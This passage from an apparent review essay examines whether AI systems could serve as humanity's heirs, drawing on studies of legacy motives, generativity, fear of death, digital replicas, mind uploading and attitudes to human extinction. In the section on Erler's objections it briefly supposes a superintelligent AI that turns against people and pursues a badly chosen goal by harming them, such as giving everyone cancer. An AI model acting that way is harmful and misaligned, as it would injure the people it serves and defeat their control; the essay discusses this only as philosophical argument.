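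Groups paid in an average of $32.00 in the rounds after the message about death, $34.00 after the one about power and $39.20 after the one about the soldiers. Without messages, groups paid in about $25.70 over a third of the game. With ten groups, the differences between the messages are too small to rank them with any confidence, but the message about death had no special advantage here.

### Doing good or being remembered

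Researchers now call the wish to make a difference the impact motive, and the wish to be remembered well the reputation motive. In the Chinese survey by Zha and colleagues, donations correlated with the impact motive at r = 0.28 and with the reputation motive at r = 0.17, equivalent to about 8 and 3 per cent of the variation in donations. People who felt that nature belonged to everyone also gave more, and only the impact motive helped explain this link. The impact motive therefore looks somewhat more important, at least for environmental donations by mostly young, well-educated people.

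The experiments cannot cleanly separate the wish to be remembered from the wish to have an impact. Zaval and colleagues asked people what they wanted to be remembered for, but told them to think about how they would have a positive impact. Paek's participants wrote about impact, but may also have imagined the gratitude that would follow. In the climate game, the players used pseudonyms and a charity planted the trees, so nobody in the future could thank them by name. This suggests that players cared about the effect or enjoyed the thought of it. Hurlstone and colleagues nonetheless write that people invest in legacies for largely selfish reasons. They take this claim from the theory, and their own results neither confirm nor refute it. A more direct test would offer some donors a public record of their gift and keep other gifts anonymous. If reflecting on one's legacy increased only the recorded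 gifts, the wish to be remembered would be the more likely cause.

### Which successors count

The Carnegie studies show that people can extend their concern beyond their own children, but they may not extend it equally to everyone. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (Imada, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered studies using a game. Players could take 3,600 points and leave the next player with less to choose from, or take 2,700 and leave the next player with the same options they had. In the first study, the researchers grouped players by whether they preferred Klee's or Kandinsky's paintings. In the second, Japanese participants imagined that the next player was Japanese, Chinese or of unknown nationality.

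| Next player | Chose to take less: painting groups (1,393 people) | Chose to take less: Japan and China (1,781 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | 58.4% | 54.3% |
| Not stated | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| Other group | 41.2% | 26.7% |

Players favoured successors from their own group, even when all they shared was a taste in painting, mainly because they felt more responsible for them. In the first study, players also reported a stronger wish to leave a legacy when the next player was from their own group, but this did not explain their choices. In the second study, a weaker legacy motive explained a small part of the reluctance to help Chinese successors. Players answered the questions about their motives after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choices.

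None of these experiments offered people a non-human successor. The environment came closest. Zaval's donors gave to a charity called Trees for the Future, so they were arguably leaving something to the trees. But the climate game and the Chinese survey presented protecting nature as a way of helping future generations of people. The energy experiment offered another organisation as the recipient, though an organisation is made up of people. Wade-Benzoni's 2006 chapter describes a broader connection to "an entity" that will outlive the giver, which could be a nation, a firm or perhaps a machine.

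The time spans were also short by the standards of people who talk about humanity's heirs. They ranged from a few hours, for the next participant in the $7 study, to the 80 years for which the trees would store carbon. Human beings would still be around to benefit at the end of each.

Imada and colleagues found that people sacrificed less for successors from another country, which gives some reason to doubt that they would sacrifice as much for a machine. But a shared preference for Klee was enough to make a stranger count as one of their own. Researchers could adapt the game by telling some players that the next player is an AI and that its points will go towards continuing a project they care about.

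## What these motives ask of an heir, and whether an AI could meet it

Players who gave up points for an AI in such a game would be treating it as a successor, but they might still not get what they wanted. Suppose a novelist dies content because she believes a publisher will bring out her last book, and the publisher then loses the manuscript. Her belief calmed her wish to live on through her work, but the wish went unfulfilled. Such a wish can also be fulfilled after someone has given up on it, as when a composer dies in despair and a stranger finds and performs his scores fifty years later.

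Calming people's wish for a legacy, without fulfilling it, is enough to explain why AI heirs attract them, and this calming is also what terror management theory describes. Someone who only wants to stop worrying about death has no reason to refuse a pill that ends the worry. Caring about the next generation is different. A teacher wants her pupils to do well, and a pill that made her certain of their success without helping them would not give her what she wants.

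Comfort still depends on expecting the wish to come true. An engineer who became convinced that future AIs would delete his work would no longer find them consoling. But unlike a mother, who can watch her son abandon what she taught him, the engineer will not live to see what machines do in ten thousand years. A distant AI heir can therefore comfort him for life even if it would have disappointed him, so his comfort is poor evidence that it will do what he hopes.

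### Conditions on a carrier

An heir has to last, though how long depends on what the person wants. A pupil who uses a skill for forty years is enough for most teachers. Someone who wants to live on symbolically will probably want an heir that lasts longer, and an AI stored as a file that anyone can copy looks more durable than a grandchild. But an AI needs hardware, electricity and someone with a reason to keep it running. While people are alive, a company has to keep paying for this and may stop. Once people are gone, the machines would have to maintain themselves.

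The carrier must also keep something recognisable. Luther's teaching survived him, but he disliked much of what his followers made of it. *On Digital Immortality's (Un)Broken Connection* (Valenti, 2025) discusses Edmund Husserl's and Maurice Merleau-Ponty's accounts of how ideas outlive people. Husserl held that writing preserves a geometer's discovery because later readers can work through it and grasp the same truth for themselves. Merleau-Ponty thought that painters carry on their predecessors' work by transforming it. By his standard, an AI could change human culture a great deal and still continue it. Both accounts assume that somebody understands the work, so a proof that is stored but never consulted survives without anyone carrying it on.

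Fox and colleagues define a legacy as attached to a person's identity, so the contribution must be traceable to its maker. This is hard for most people whose writing an AI has learned from. A woman who spent years answering gardening questions on a forum supplied a tiny fraction of the text, and the model would probably be much the same without her. An engineer who invented part of the training method can more easily claim the result as his. An AI heir therefore offers a much clearer legacy to the few people who build it than to the millions who supplied the words. Symbolic immortality is less demanding, because a patriot can feel she lives on in a nation whose history books never mention her.

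Someone who cares about recipients needs an heir that can fare well or badly. Unlike a book, a pupil can be ill, poor or unhappy. If an AI has no interests of its own, people can repair or improve it but can't benefit it. If it does have interests, which philosophers dispute, it could be a proper object of generative care, and its makers might owe it something, as parents do their children.

Lastly, givers may want the heir to need or value what they give. The evidence on this is mixed. *The lived experience of well-being in retirement* cites research by Tabuchi and colleagues, who found that the benefit older people get from generativity depends partly on whether the young appreciate or reject their efforts. But the retirees interviewed for the paper itself wanted to leave a mark on their grandchildren's lives whatever the young thought about it. Appreciation may have more effect on how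 rewarding people find giving than on whether they want to give. Developers can train an AI to express gratitude, so its gratitude may not be evidence that it values what it is given.

The table gives the conditions for someone who holds one of the wishes in a pure form, though most people hold a mixture.

| What the carrier must do | Care for the next generation | Wish for a legacy | Symbolic immortality |
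|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Long enough to help the recipient | Beyond the giver's death | As long as possible |
| Keep recognisable content | Only if the content is useful | Yes | Yes |
| Allow people to trace the contribution | No | Yes | Not necessarily, since belonging can be enough |
| Fare well or badly | Yes | No, if it benefits someone who can | No |
| Need or value the gift | Need it, at least | Value it, for those who want to be remembered | Perhaps, if living on requires an audience |

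An AI best meets the conditions that matter for legacy and symbolic immortality. Whether it meets the two that matter most for care depends on whether things can go well or badly for it, and its developers cannot settle that question by making it more capable.

### Can one carrier replace another?

An AI can take the place of a child or a pupil only if people can substitute one carrier of their legacy for another. People without children are the obvious group to study, since most adults rely on children to carry their legacy.

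Rothrauff and Cooney (2008), in *The Role of Generativity in Psychological Well-Being*, used a 1995 American survey to compare 289 childless adults with 2,218 parents, all aged 35 to 74. They measured generativity with five scales, including the short Loyola scale and questions about civic obligation and community involvement, and well-being with questions on six areas of life, such as purpose and relationships with others. With age, education, income and health held constant, childless adults who scored one standard deviation higher on generativity scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on well-being, compared with 0.42 for parents. The link between generativity and well-being did not differ significantly between childless adults and parents, between childless women and mothers, or between childless men and fathers.

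This suggests that childless people get as much out of generativity as parents do, but it doesn't show that they are as generative. Rothrauff and Cooney nevertheless conclude that parents have no advantage in establishing generativity, and that their results refute the earlier finding that fathers score higher than childless men. To support either claim, they would have had to compare average scores. Their survey also could not distinguish people who had chosen not to have children from people who had wanted them, and these groups may differ considerably in how much they need a substitute for children. As in most research on generativity, contented people may simply rate their own contributions more highly.

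There is better reason to think that activities outside the family matter to parents themselves. In an earlier analysis of the same survey, An and Cooney found that community involvement and similar activities predicted parents' well-being more strongly than experiences with their own children did. *Social aspects of childlessness experiences in midlife and late adulthood*, a review of research, describes alternatives for people without children. Childless women in the United States mentored younger people and took on surrogate family roles. In Britain, some men who had wanted children and could not have them became "fictive grandfathers" through friends and relatives.

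So people can find a substitute for a child of their own, as the adoption experiments also suggest. But the substitute is another person, usually a younger one who benefits from the attention. The evidence that a work or an institution can replace a person is weaker. Wisman and Goldenberg's results on careers and Scott's on nations both depend on reminders of death, and they concern comfort rather than fulfilment. A woman whose career calms her fear of death may feel less need of a child for that purpose, but the career may not do everything else for her that a child would have done.

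Some people will accept no substitute, even when they want an heir for comfort. Martha Graham would not let another dancer take her roles, and a machine seems unlikely to have pleased her more. A person who already treats a scientific field or a company as a kind of child might accept an AI heir more easily, since an AI that continues its work resembles what they are attached to.

### Three statements, with people and without them

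We can make the comparison concrete by applying one Loyola scale statement from each of the three factors that Wang and colleagues found to an example. Suppose a midwife has spent thirty years learning how to turn babies that are lying the wrong way round, and before she retires, she spends several months explaining her technique to an AI.

| Statement | The AI while people are alive | The AI after humanity has gone |
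|---|---|---|
| Aiding the next generation: "I try to pass along the knowledge I have gained through my experiences" | The AI teaches trainees who will use the technique | The AI still holds the technique, but there are no births |
| Maintaining the world: "I feel as though I have done nothing of worth to contribute to others" (scored in reverse) | Mothers and babies go on benefiting | She helped people while they lived, but the AI adds nothing unless it counts as one of the "others" |
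| Legacy: "I feel as though my contributions will exist after I die" | The technique survives, and the legacy is clearer if the AI credits her | The technique still exists in the AI's memory |

While people are alive, the AI serves all three statements much as a good textbook would, though perhaps less well than an apprentice. The midwife may miss the company of trainees who need her, and the AI may pass on her knowledge without her name.

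After humanity has gone, only the legacy statement still applies easily, partly because it doesn't specify who will be there, whether they will be glad, or what the contributions will be for. Fox and colleagues' definition is stricter because it requires an effect on other people. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, also connects the wish to an audience. He argues that exactly when humanity dies out makes no difference from an impersonal point of view, but that people reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work. If that is what the midwife wants, an archive will not satisfy her, and an AI will do so only if it can think about her in the relevant sense.

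Other occupations might leave more for an AI heir to use. A mathematician's theorem could be as useful to a machine as to a student, so she might say that she had passed on her knowledge even if no human ever read it. She would be right if the machine counts as a member of the next generation. If it has interests and benefits from the theorem, it may be fair to call it her pupil; otherwise she has only stored her knowledge. People whose work consists largely of information, such as software engineers, will find it easier to imagine an AI heir than people who nurse, cook or deliver babies.

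Care for the young fits the second future worst, because extinction removes the young. An adult who wants today's toddlers to have grandchildren will not get her wish from a civilisation of machines, however impressive. Belief in the species also fits it poorly. Someone who thinks that machines should replace humanity because people are cruel or stupid has largely lost that belief. A person can think science and art are worthwhile without caring who pursues them, but one who keeps faith in humankind itself has a reason to want humans to continue.

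The three factors are correlated (at 0.42 to 0.67 among the Australians), but loosely enough that many people with strong legacy motives would care less than average about the next generation. If scores follow bell curves, about 18 to 32 per cent of people who are one standard deviation above average on legacy would be below average on care for the next generation. These people might find an heir without humans tolerable, although nobody has asked them.

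### Artificial successors as insurance

*Human Extinction and AI*, by the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), makes one of the more detailed proposals for an heir after extinction. They argue that human beings collectively are valuable for their own sake, and they borrow from Guy Kahane the thought that if nothing of comparable value exists elsewhere, human extinction would be a loss on a cosmic scale. They do not want machines to replace humanity, but a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change or an incurable virus, might one day make extinction unavoidable. In that case, they think, people should try to rescue part of the value by building successors that could live where humans could not.

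The successors would be humanoid robots, and many of them would imitate particular people. Lavazza and Vilaça take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes a robot will learn to take the place of her sick daughter. Each of these robots would receive a person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, and would learn the person's character from their past behaviour. Other robots would have an average human psychology with some added traits. All the robots would share certain dispositions, presumably including rationality, an aversion to harming others and an appreciation of what humans appreciate.

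There would be too few robots to copy everyone, so somebody would have to choose. Lavazza and Vilaça consider favouring writers and artists, who can express a wide range of feelings, and the old, who have had more experiences. They also consider moral heroes, but doubt that a population made up entirely of kind and submissive robots would flourish. Because people would never agree on whom to choose, they propose leaving the choice to a machine-learning algorithm, which experts would build under worldwide supervision and people could vote to rely on. The choice still would not be neutral, since the experts would have to decide what counts as a good result.

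Lavazza and Vilaça say little about motives. They think that many people would obviously want a successor, some because they believe they deserve one, and others because they would like to live on in another form, as parents do through children and culture. They offer no evidence for this. Their description of the wish to live on is plausible, but their plan would disappoint most people who have that wish. Someone the algorithm passes over would have no successor of her own, and could take comfort only in belonging to the humanity the robots represent. Selecting traits would also change what survives. A robot society without aggression or prejudice might be better than ours, but some people would not recognise themselves in it.

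The robots would probably not be conscious as humans are. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that some value would be lost as a result, but argue that some would remain. The robots could behave well towards one another, even sacrificing themselves, without having moral motives in the usual sense. They could go on acquiring knowledge. They might also restart life from chemicals if it had died out, or speed up evolution towards beings like us.

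#### Erler's and Glannon's objections

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that the effort of building successors would be better spent on preventing extinction. He adds that the plan might not work if AI were the threat, because a superintelligent AI that had turned against people could also stop them from building successors. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a large enough network of successors might resist it. Erler replies that if people had AI safe and powerful enough to protect the successors, they could presumably use it to protect themselves.

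Lavazza and Vilaça had also speculated that an AI that destroyed humanity might itself be a kind of "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it and it would incorporate much of what they had done. Erler finds this unlikely. In the standard scenario, the AI is a powerful tool that pursues a badly chosen goal, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure sooner. Such a machine would have learned from human work, but it would not be an heir in any sense that the teacher, the donor or the novelist would care about, because it would put that work to a use they would hate.

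Erler then supposes that the plan succeeds, and asks how much the resulting world would be worth. He grants that on some theories of identity a person could survive as an unconscious machine if its memories, beliefs and desires were suitably connected with hers, and that on some theories of well-being this could be good for her, since she could still gain knowledge or complete her projects. But he doubts that such goods amount to much when nobody experiences anything. He asks how many of us would want to live extra years as a kind of sleepwalker and finish an ambitious novel that no one, including us, would ever consciously read. He makes the same point about a world full of programs like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, each reaching new levels of achievement in its own field with no conscious being to notice.

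The unread novel directly challenges the idea that an AI can carry on human projects. A novelist who wants readers will agree with Erler that the finished book gives her little. A novelist who cares only that the book exists may disagree, and Erler's appeal to what most of us would choose will not persuade her. No study has compared how common the two wishes are.

In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça answer that people can try to prevent extinction and prepare successors at the same time, just as a careful driver also buys insurance. This is fair, but it doesn't fully address Erler's worry that both efforts draw on the same limited resources. Lavazza and Vilaça largely concede the point about consciousness, agreeing that an AI without it would not preserve the value that human beings have. They argue that the successors' worth would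 lie in protecting the human heritage and creating new forms of life that could become conscious. They also suggest hybrids combining computers with lab-grown human brain tissue.

This answer makes the robots caretakers. Most of their value would depend on how likely they were to bring conscious beings back, and nobody knows how to estimate that. The answer also changes which motives the plan could satisfy. If the robots one day re-created something like human beings, there would be births again, and the midwife's technique would be useful. Her care for future people could then justify building the robots.

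The philosopher Walter Glannon also asked whether creating such beings could produce value, and whether they would be too different in kind from us to count as continuing it. In a separate reply, Lavazza and Vilaça argue that even robots without feelings could serve as active witnesses to what humans did. On the difference in kind, they cite an experiment in which GPT-4 behaved much like randomly chosen people in tests of trust, fairness, cooperation and personality. But we would expect this of a system that learned from human writing, and the result doesn't bear on whether GPT-4 is a subject that can value anything. It is better evidence that an AI can keep recognisable human content.

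Glannon also wondered whether an algorithm that selected only good traits would deprive the successors of the freedom to fall. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that the robots would need some freedom to cope with an unpredictable environment, so nobody could guarantee that they would build a good society. They add that people have made moral progress without perfect standards and that successors could share some of our values and goals. On this view, the robots would be more like children, who can reject what their parents hand down. That should trouble anyone who wants a reliable carrier, because robots that are free to adapt could also stop caring about what they were meant to carry, such as Shakespeare's work.

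### Copies of a single person

Lavazza and Vilaça's robots would imitate people in a world with no people left. Developers already make simpler imitations for the living. After a close friend died in a traffic accident, Eugenia Kuyda used their saved conversations to create a chatbot version of him, and she went on to found the company behind the Replika app. Karpus and Strasser (2025) tell this story in *Persons and their Digital Replicas* and ask whether a person in any sense continues to exist in such a copy.

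They start from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that what matters in survival is *psychological connectedness*, the links of memory, belief, desire and character that join a person to her earlier and later selves. These links come in degrees. Parfit imagines a machine that destroys a traveller's body and rebuilds it elsewhere with all her psychology intact, and argues that this would be about as good as ordinary survival. A few copying errors would hardly matter, but a great many would produce somebody else. Parfit thought that in cases between these, there may be no fact about whether the traveller has survived.

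Karpus and Strasser extend this idea to chatbots. A copy that reproduced everything about a person's psychology would continue her almost completely, but nobody can build one. A realistic copy has some of her opinions and habits of speech and, they assume, no conscious experience. If psychological connectedness doesn't require consciousness, a "sliver" of her continues in the copy; otherwise, nothing does. They leave the question open.

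Even if the copy contains nothing of the person, it can connect her with others, as a book can. On this view, someone who reads Parfit and sincerely adopts one of his beliefs from him has taken on a small part of Parfit, whereas someone who reads him and concludes the opposite has only been influenced. Karpus and Strasser admit that many will find this absurd, since it would mean that parts of Jesus and Muhammad continue in their followers. For anyone who accepts it, the view gives a fairly precise meaning to the idea of living on through one's pupils.

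A chatbot's makers can give it far more information about a person than she would put into a book, including her tastes and everyday remarks. But a book presents the author's own words, while a chatbot composes new ones and so does part of the interpreting. If its answers are wrong, listeners will adopt beliefs she never held and credit them to her, so her legacy could be vivid but partly false. Valenti, who is cautious for a different reason, thinks that talking to a chatbot of the dead brings them back no better than visiting a grave or rereading old letters, though it may offer a new way to remember them.

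A chatbot that copies one person does well on the condition that an AI trained on everyone's writing fails, because it is obvious whose contribution it carries. But it needs an audience at least as much as a book does. If connectedness requires consciousness, the copy can pass slivers of the person only to conscious beings, and after human extinction there might be none. It would then preserve nothing of the person, even if it ran for a million years. It could preserve a little of the person without an audience only if connectedness does not require consciousness.

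Parfit himself took comfort in no longer believing in a deep, all-or-nothing self. He wrote that the change left him less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about the lives of others. On his account, future people who remembered him or acted on his advice would preserve some of the relations that his death would otherwise break. A reader who shares his attitude may see less need for a copy of themselves and more reason to care whether people will exist in the future.

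An AI copy of the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows how far the content condition can already be met, and that not everyone wants such a copy to last. Strasser and several colleagues, including Dennett, gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, further training on his writings, then put philosophical questions to both him and the program. Even experts found it difficult to tell his answers from the machine's, and people without training in philosophy did no better than chance. Dennett had agreed to the experiment on the condition that no third party would get access to the program and that it would not outlive him. After he died in 2024, his colleagues deleted it.

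## Death, lasting influence and attitudes to machines: the direct studies

Even an AI well suited to carrying on people's work might not appeal to anyone as an heir. If fear of death or the wish for lasting influence makes AI heirs appealing, people with more of either should see such machines differently from people with less. A few researchers have looked for such links, but their studies used androids, robot surgeons, a coffee machine and a story about a scientist who copies his mind into a computer. Most of their findings are small, and applying any of them to AI heirs requires some inference.

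### Robots and reminders of death

Very humanlike robots can seem eerie. In 1970 the robot designer Masahiro Mori predicted that robots would seem more familiar the more they resembled people, until a close likeness with small flaws became unsettling. He called this drop in familiarity the uncanny valley. Karl MacDorman proposed in *Androids as an Experimental Apparatus* (2005) that such robots unsettle people by reminding them of death.

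He recruited 63 volunteers through an online gaming site. He showed 31 of them a photograph of the head and chest of an android that was switched off, with its eyes rolled upwards, and the other 32 a photograph of a young woman. After a delay, everyone rated two politicians, one charismatic and one who stressed consultation. They also rated two foreign students, one who praised the participant's country and one who criticised it. Earlier experiments had found that reminders of death made people favour the charismatic leader and the student who praised their country.

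All the answers differed in the predicted direction. For example, people who had seen the android preferred the flattering student to the critical one by 22 votes to 9, while the others split 16 to 16. That difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.09), and MacDorman got a significant result only when he combined the answers (p = 0.03). People who had seen the android also completed more death-related words, on average 1.75 out of a possible seven against 1.23, but this difference was not significant.

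MacDorman points out that the result applies to only one image, an odd one. One woman he interviewed said that the android reminded her of death, while another replied that something that had never been alive could not be dead. If the effect is real, any corpse-like face might produce it, whether or not it belongs to a machine. The experiment also relied on the kind of ratings that death reminders did not change in later large replications.

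In *The effects of caregiving robots on mortality salience with the elderly*, Gruber (2020) showed elderly people in institutional care a video of either a human carer or a care robot that did not look human. The two groups did not differ significantly in fear of death or in how easily death-related thoughts came to mind. Perhaps only humanlike robots remind people of death, but comparing this experiment with MacDorman's cannot settle this, because the participants differed as well as the robots.

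Thoughts of death might also change how people see a robot. In *Going under Dr. Robot's knife* (2024), 196 people judged an autonomous robot surgeon that looked either more or less human, some of them after thinking about death. People who had not thought about death trusted the more humanlike surgeon more and were more willing to let it operate on them. Thinking about death raised both ratings for the less humanlike surgeon to about the level of the more humanlike one, whose ratings did not rise.

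This could mean that thinking about death makes people like machines more, or that it makes them care more about getting an operation that could keep them alive and less about the surgeon's face. The experiment was also small for its purpose. With about 49 people in each of the four groups, a comparison of two groups has 80 per cent power only if the true difference is at least d = 0.57. Showing that death reminders affect one robot more than another takes even more people.

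Sonmez and two colleagues (2024) expected thoughts of death to affect attitudes to humanlike products, because some research suggests that such thoughts make people want company and a sense of control, and that humanlike products can provide both. In the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, they had 219 Turkish students write about either death or film awards and then rate a coffee machine whose buttons sat either side by side, like eyes, or one above the other.

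Thinking about death made no significant difference to how much the students liked or wanted either version. A second experiment, in which each participant saw both versions, also found no effect of death reminders, although people much preferred the machine with a face. The first experiment had enough participants to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5), but could easily have missed the smaller effects that remain plausible for death reminders. The pandemic may also have kept death on everyone's mind, including those who wrote about films. A coffee machine with a face can offer company at most, so neither experiment tested whether people hope to live on through a machine.

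### Uploading a mind

Mind uploading, the speculative transfer of a person's mind to a computer, is more closely related to the wish to outlast death. In 2018, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, reported four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read a story based on a procedure described by Hans Moravec, the roboticist who called future machines our descendants. In it, tiny machines enter a scientist's brain, replace his neurons one by one and copy each to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then judged what he had done, for example whether he had acted morally or deserved punishment.

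Interest in science fiction predicted approval of the upload in all four samples. Laakasuo and colleagues measured fear of death in only one of them, 221 visitors to a Finnish public library. Among people of the same age and gender, with the same interest in science fiction and attitude to suicide, those who scored one point higher on a seven-point scale of death anxiety approved of the upload by an average of 0.15 points more (95% interval 0.01 to 0.29). The corresponding difference for interest in science fiction was 0.26 points. When the researchers also took account of how easily people felt disgust, the difference for death anxiety fell to 0.11 points and was no longer statistically significant.

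The evidence that fear of death makes uploading attractive is therefore one small association in one sample. Interest in science fiction was the more reliable predictor, but people who already like such ideas may choose to read about them, so this does not show that reading science fiction changes anyone's mind.

People who valued purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned uploading more. In another of the studies, 160 participants read that the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination made no significant difference to their judgments, but with about 40 people reading each version, the study could have detected only fairly large differences.

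People's views of the scientist may depend on whether they think he has died. Laakasuo and colleagues report that people who condemned suicide approved of uploading more, and they infer that people see uploading as a way to extend life. But they also say that high scores on their suicide scale indicate acceptance of suicide, and the scale includes the statement "People should have the right to take their own lives". If they scored it that way, the finding is reversed, and people who accepted suicide approved of uploading more, perhaps because they see both as a person's own choice about his body. The association disappeared when the researchers controlled for people's wider moral views, so it is weak evidence for either interpretation.

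#### People who feel that they matter

In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) later gave a version of the same story to 1,007 people online, about a third of them atheists, and asked about their beliefs about death and their own importance. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among people who thought the mind ends with the body, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed it survives in some form.

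Participants had also answered questions about the meaning of their lives, such as whether they agreed that "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters". People who felt more strongly that they mattered approved less of uploading (r = −0.19, about 4 per cent of the variation). Having clear goals and feeling that life makes sense were more weakly linked to disapproval, and those links disappeared once the researchers controlled for mattering. The link with mattering appeared among believers, non-believers and people who were unsure.

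One explanation in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* is that people who feel that they matter expect to leave a legacy and so already feel symbolically immortal, which means a technology for living forever offers them less. This fits Scott's suggestion that routes to immortality compete. It also fits an experiment by Vail and colleagues (2020), described in the same paper, in which the prospect of extending life indefinitely reduced atheists' fear of death but the idea of a soul living on did not.

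The researchers base this explanation on the questions about mattering, which also concern the future, unlike those about having goals and making sense of life. But someone can believe her life matters without expecting anyone to remember her in a century. The researchers acknowledge that people who feel they matter may instead regard the human body as sacred and object to uploading as a violation of the natural order. They also note that having no need for something is different from thinking it wrong, as people who don't need glasses don't condemn those who wear them. Feeling that one has secured a legacy might explain a lack of interest in uploading, but it explains moral disapproval less well. The researchers did not preregister these analyses.

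#### Why a copy is not an heir

Attitudes to uploading tell us little directly about attitudes to AI heirs. The scientist in the story hopes to wake up in the computer and carry on with his own plans, which is literal immortality, whereas an heir takes over from someone who has died. If fear of death makes a novelist want to upload her mind, it might also make her less interested in an heir than a colleague who accepts death would be.

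People can also approve of the scientist's choice without giving up anything of their own, since everyone else in the story remains alive and nobody has to hand over the future to a machine. A reader who thinks people may do as they like with their own brains could approve of uploading and still be horrified by successionism.

The distinction is less clear for readers who think that a copy is a different person. To them, the scientist has died and left behind a machine with his memories, which is something like an heir. The 2023 survey used a story in which his body dies, to avoid having two copies of him at once, but participants did not say whether they thought the mind in the computer was still his. Some may have been judging a man's survival and others his legacy.

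### Generativity, legacy and religion

Only one study appears to have related generativity directly to attitudes toward AI. *Predictors of Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint, describes a survey of 176 British adults with an average age of 41. The survey measured generative concern with the Loyola scale and attitudes to AI with a general questionnaire. People with more generative concern had slightly more favourable attitudes to AI, but the link was not statistically significant (β = 0.136, p = 0.072). β is similar to a correlation, but with the other measured characteristics held constant. Generative concern was more clearly linked to support for sustainability (β = 0.287).

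The survey was too small to distinguish a weak link from none, since detecting a correlation of 0.136 with 80 per cent power requires about 420 people. Demographic characteristics such as gender explained 37.1 per cent of the variation in attitudes to AI, with men more favourable than women. Adding the remaining measures, including generativity, raised this only to 39.6 per cent.

A total score on the Loyola scale could also hide opposite effects. A person who worries about what AI will do to children might dislike it, while one who hopes her work will outlast her might see it as an opportunity. If these effects cancelled out, a study of total scores would find no link. Someone can also like AI because it helps with spreadsheets, without wanting it to inherit anything.

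According to Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), people who endorse longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the distant future, report stronger legacy motivation. They are also more aware of extinction threats and more generous towards future generations. These are correlations from questionnaires about a human future, so we cannot tell from them whether the same people would accept a non-human one. But anyone who explains successionism by a strong wish for a legacy also has to explain why this wish usually seems to go with concern for future people.

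Religious people tend to have more negative attitudes toward AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports that more religious people were more anxious about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. A second survey, of 411 religious Americans, also linked greater religiosity with more negative attitudes. The explanations the researchers examined were moral conservatism, the belief that God created people in his own image, and an aversion to "playing God". A believer can object to AI on any of these grounds without considering her own death, so the findings do not show that people who expect to go to heaven have less need of a digital heir. The surveys also cannot show whether religion causes the negative attitudes.

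Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 Americans about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself. More religious people expected worse consequences (a correlation of 0.21), but their general attitudes to AI were not significantly different. Participants with programming skills expected slightly fewer bad consequences than those without, but the two groups did not differ significantly in fear of the singularity.

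One of the seven statements about fear was "I fear for future generations if the technological singularity comes to reality". This was the survey's closest measure of generative concern about AI. But Coelho and colleagues combined it with statements about general worries, such as AI becoming uncontrollable, so their result doesn't show how many people were concerned about future generations in particular.

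### How bad people think human extinction would be

Successionists accept a future without humans, so it matters what other people think would be lost. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied this with 2,507 people in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. In a first survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called human extinction bad, and people who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse (r = 0.51). People who expect humanity to do badly may therefore mind its extinction less, even if they have no wish for an heir.

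The main experiments used a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying.

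People who care mainly about the deaths should choose the first difference, because far more people die between those two outcomes. People who care mainly about humanity's future should choose the second, because survivors could rebuild and an extinct species cannot. Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the second find extinction "uniquely bad". They varied the question for different groups, with these results among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order:

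| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad: Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad: United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and the future would otherwise be very long and happy | 77% | 67% |

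The American result for the infertility version was the only one that did not differ significantly from the standard version, and it came close to significance. Oxford students showed a similar pattern: 37 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the standard version, and 77 per cent did in the version where the future would be happy. By contrast, people who worked to reduce the risk of extinction consistently found it uniquely bad.

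Most people therefore seem to think first of the victims, whom an AI heir would not help. An heir could replace only some of what people lose in the second difference, the future that would have followed, so it may seem irrelevant to someone who is thinking about billions of deaths. The infertility version is closer to a peaceful succession, since humanity would end without anybody being killed. Even then, fewer than half of the participants in either country thought that the loss of the last survivors mattered more than the loss of the first 80 per cent.

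The version with a happy future told participants that if everyone died, no humans would ever live again and all human knowledge and culture would be lost. Schubert and colleagues did not separate these two losses, so we do not know which one changed people's answers. An AI heir could save the knowledge and culture, but it could not give future people happy lives. If the loss of culture changed the answers, many people might see some consolation in an heir. If it was the loss of happy people, an AI would need to have a good life of its own to make up for it, and even that might not be enough.

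People can also think extinction would be very bad without making its prevention their top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought society should devote far more resources to preventing extinction, but saw it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, while participants thought it would have to be around 30 per cent for prevention to become the top priority. Giving them reasons to rank prevention higher had little effect. A few sentences can evidently change how people compare two catastrophes more easily than they can change their priorities.

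### The missing study

Nobody seems to have published a study of how seeing AI as humanity's successor or descendant relates to generativity, legacy motives or fear of death. The research above cannot fill this gap, because it measures either these motives without reference to AI heirs or attitudes to machines that are not heirs.

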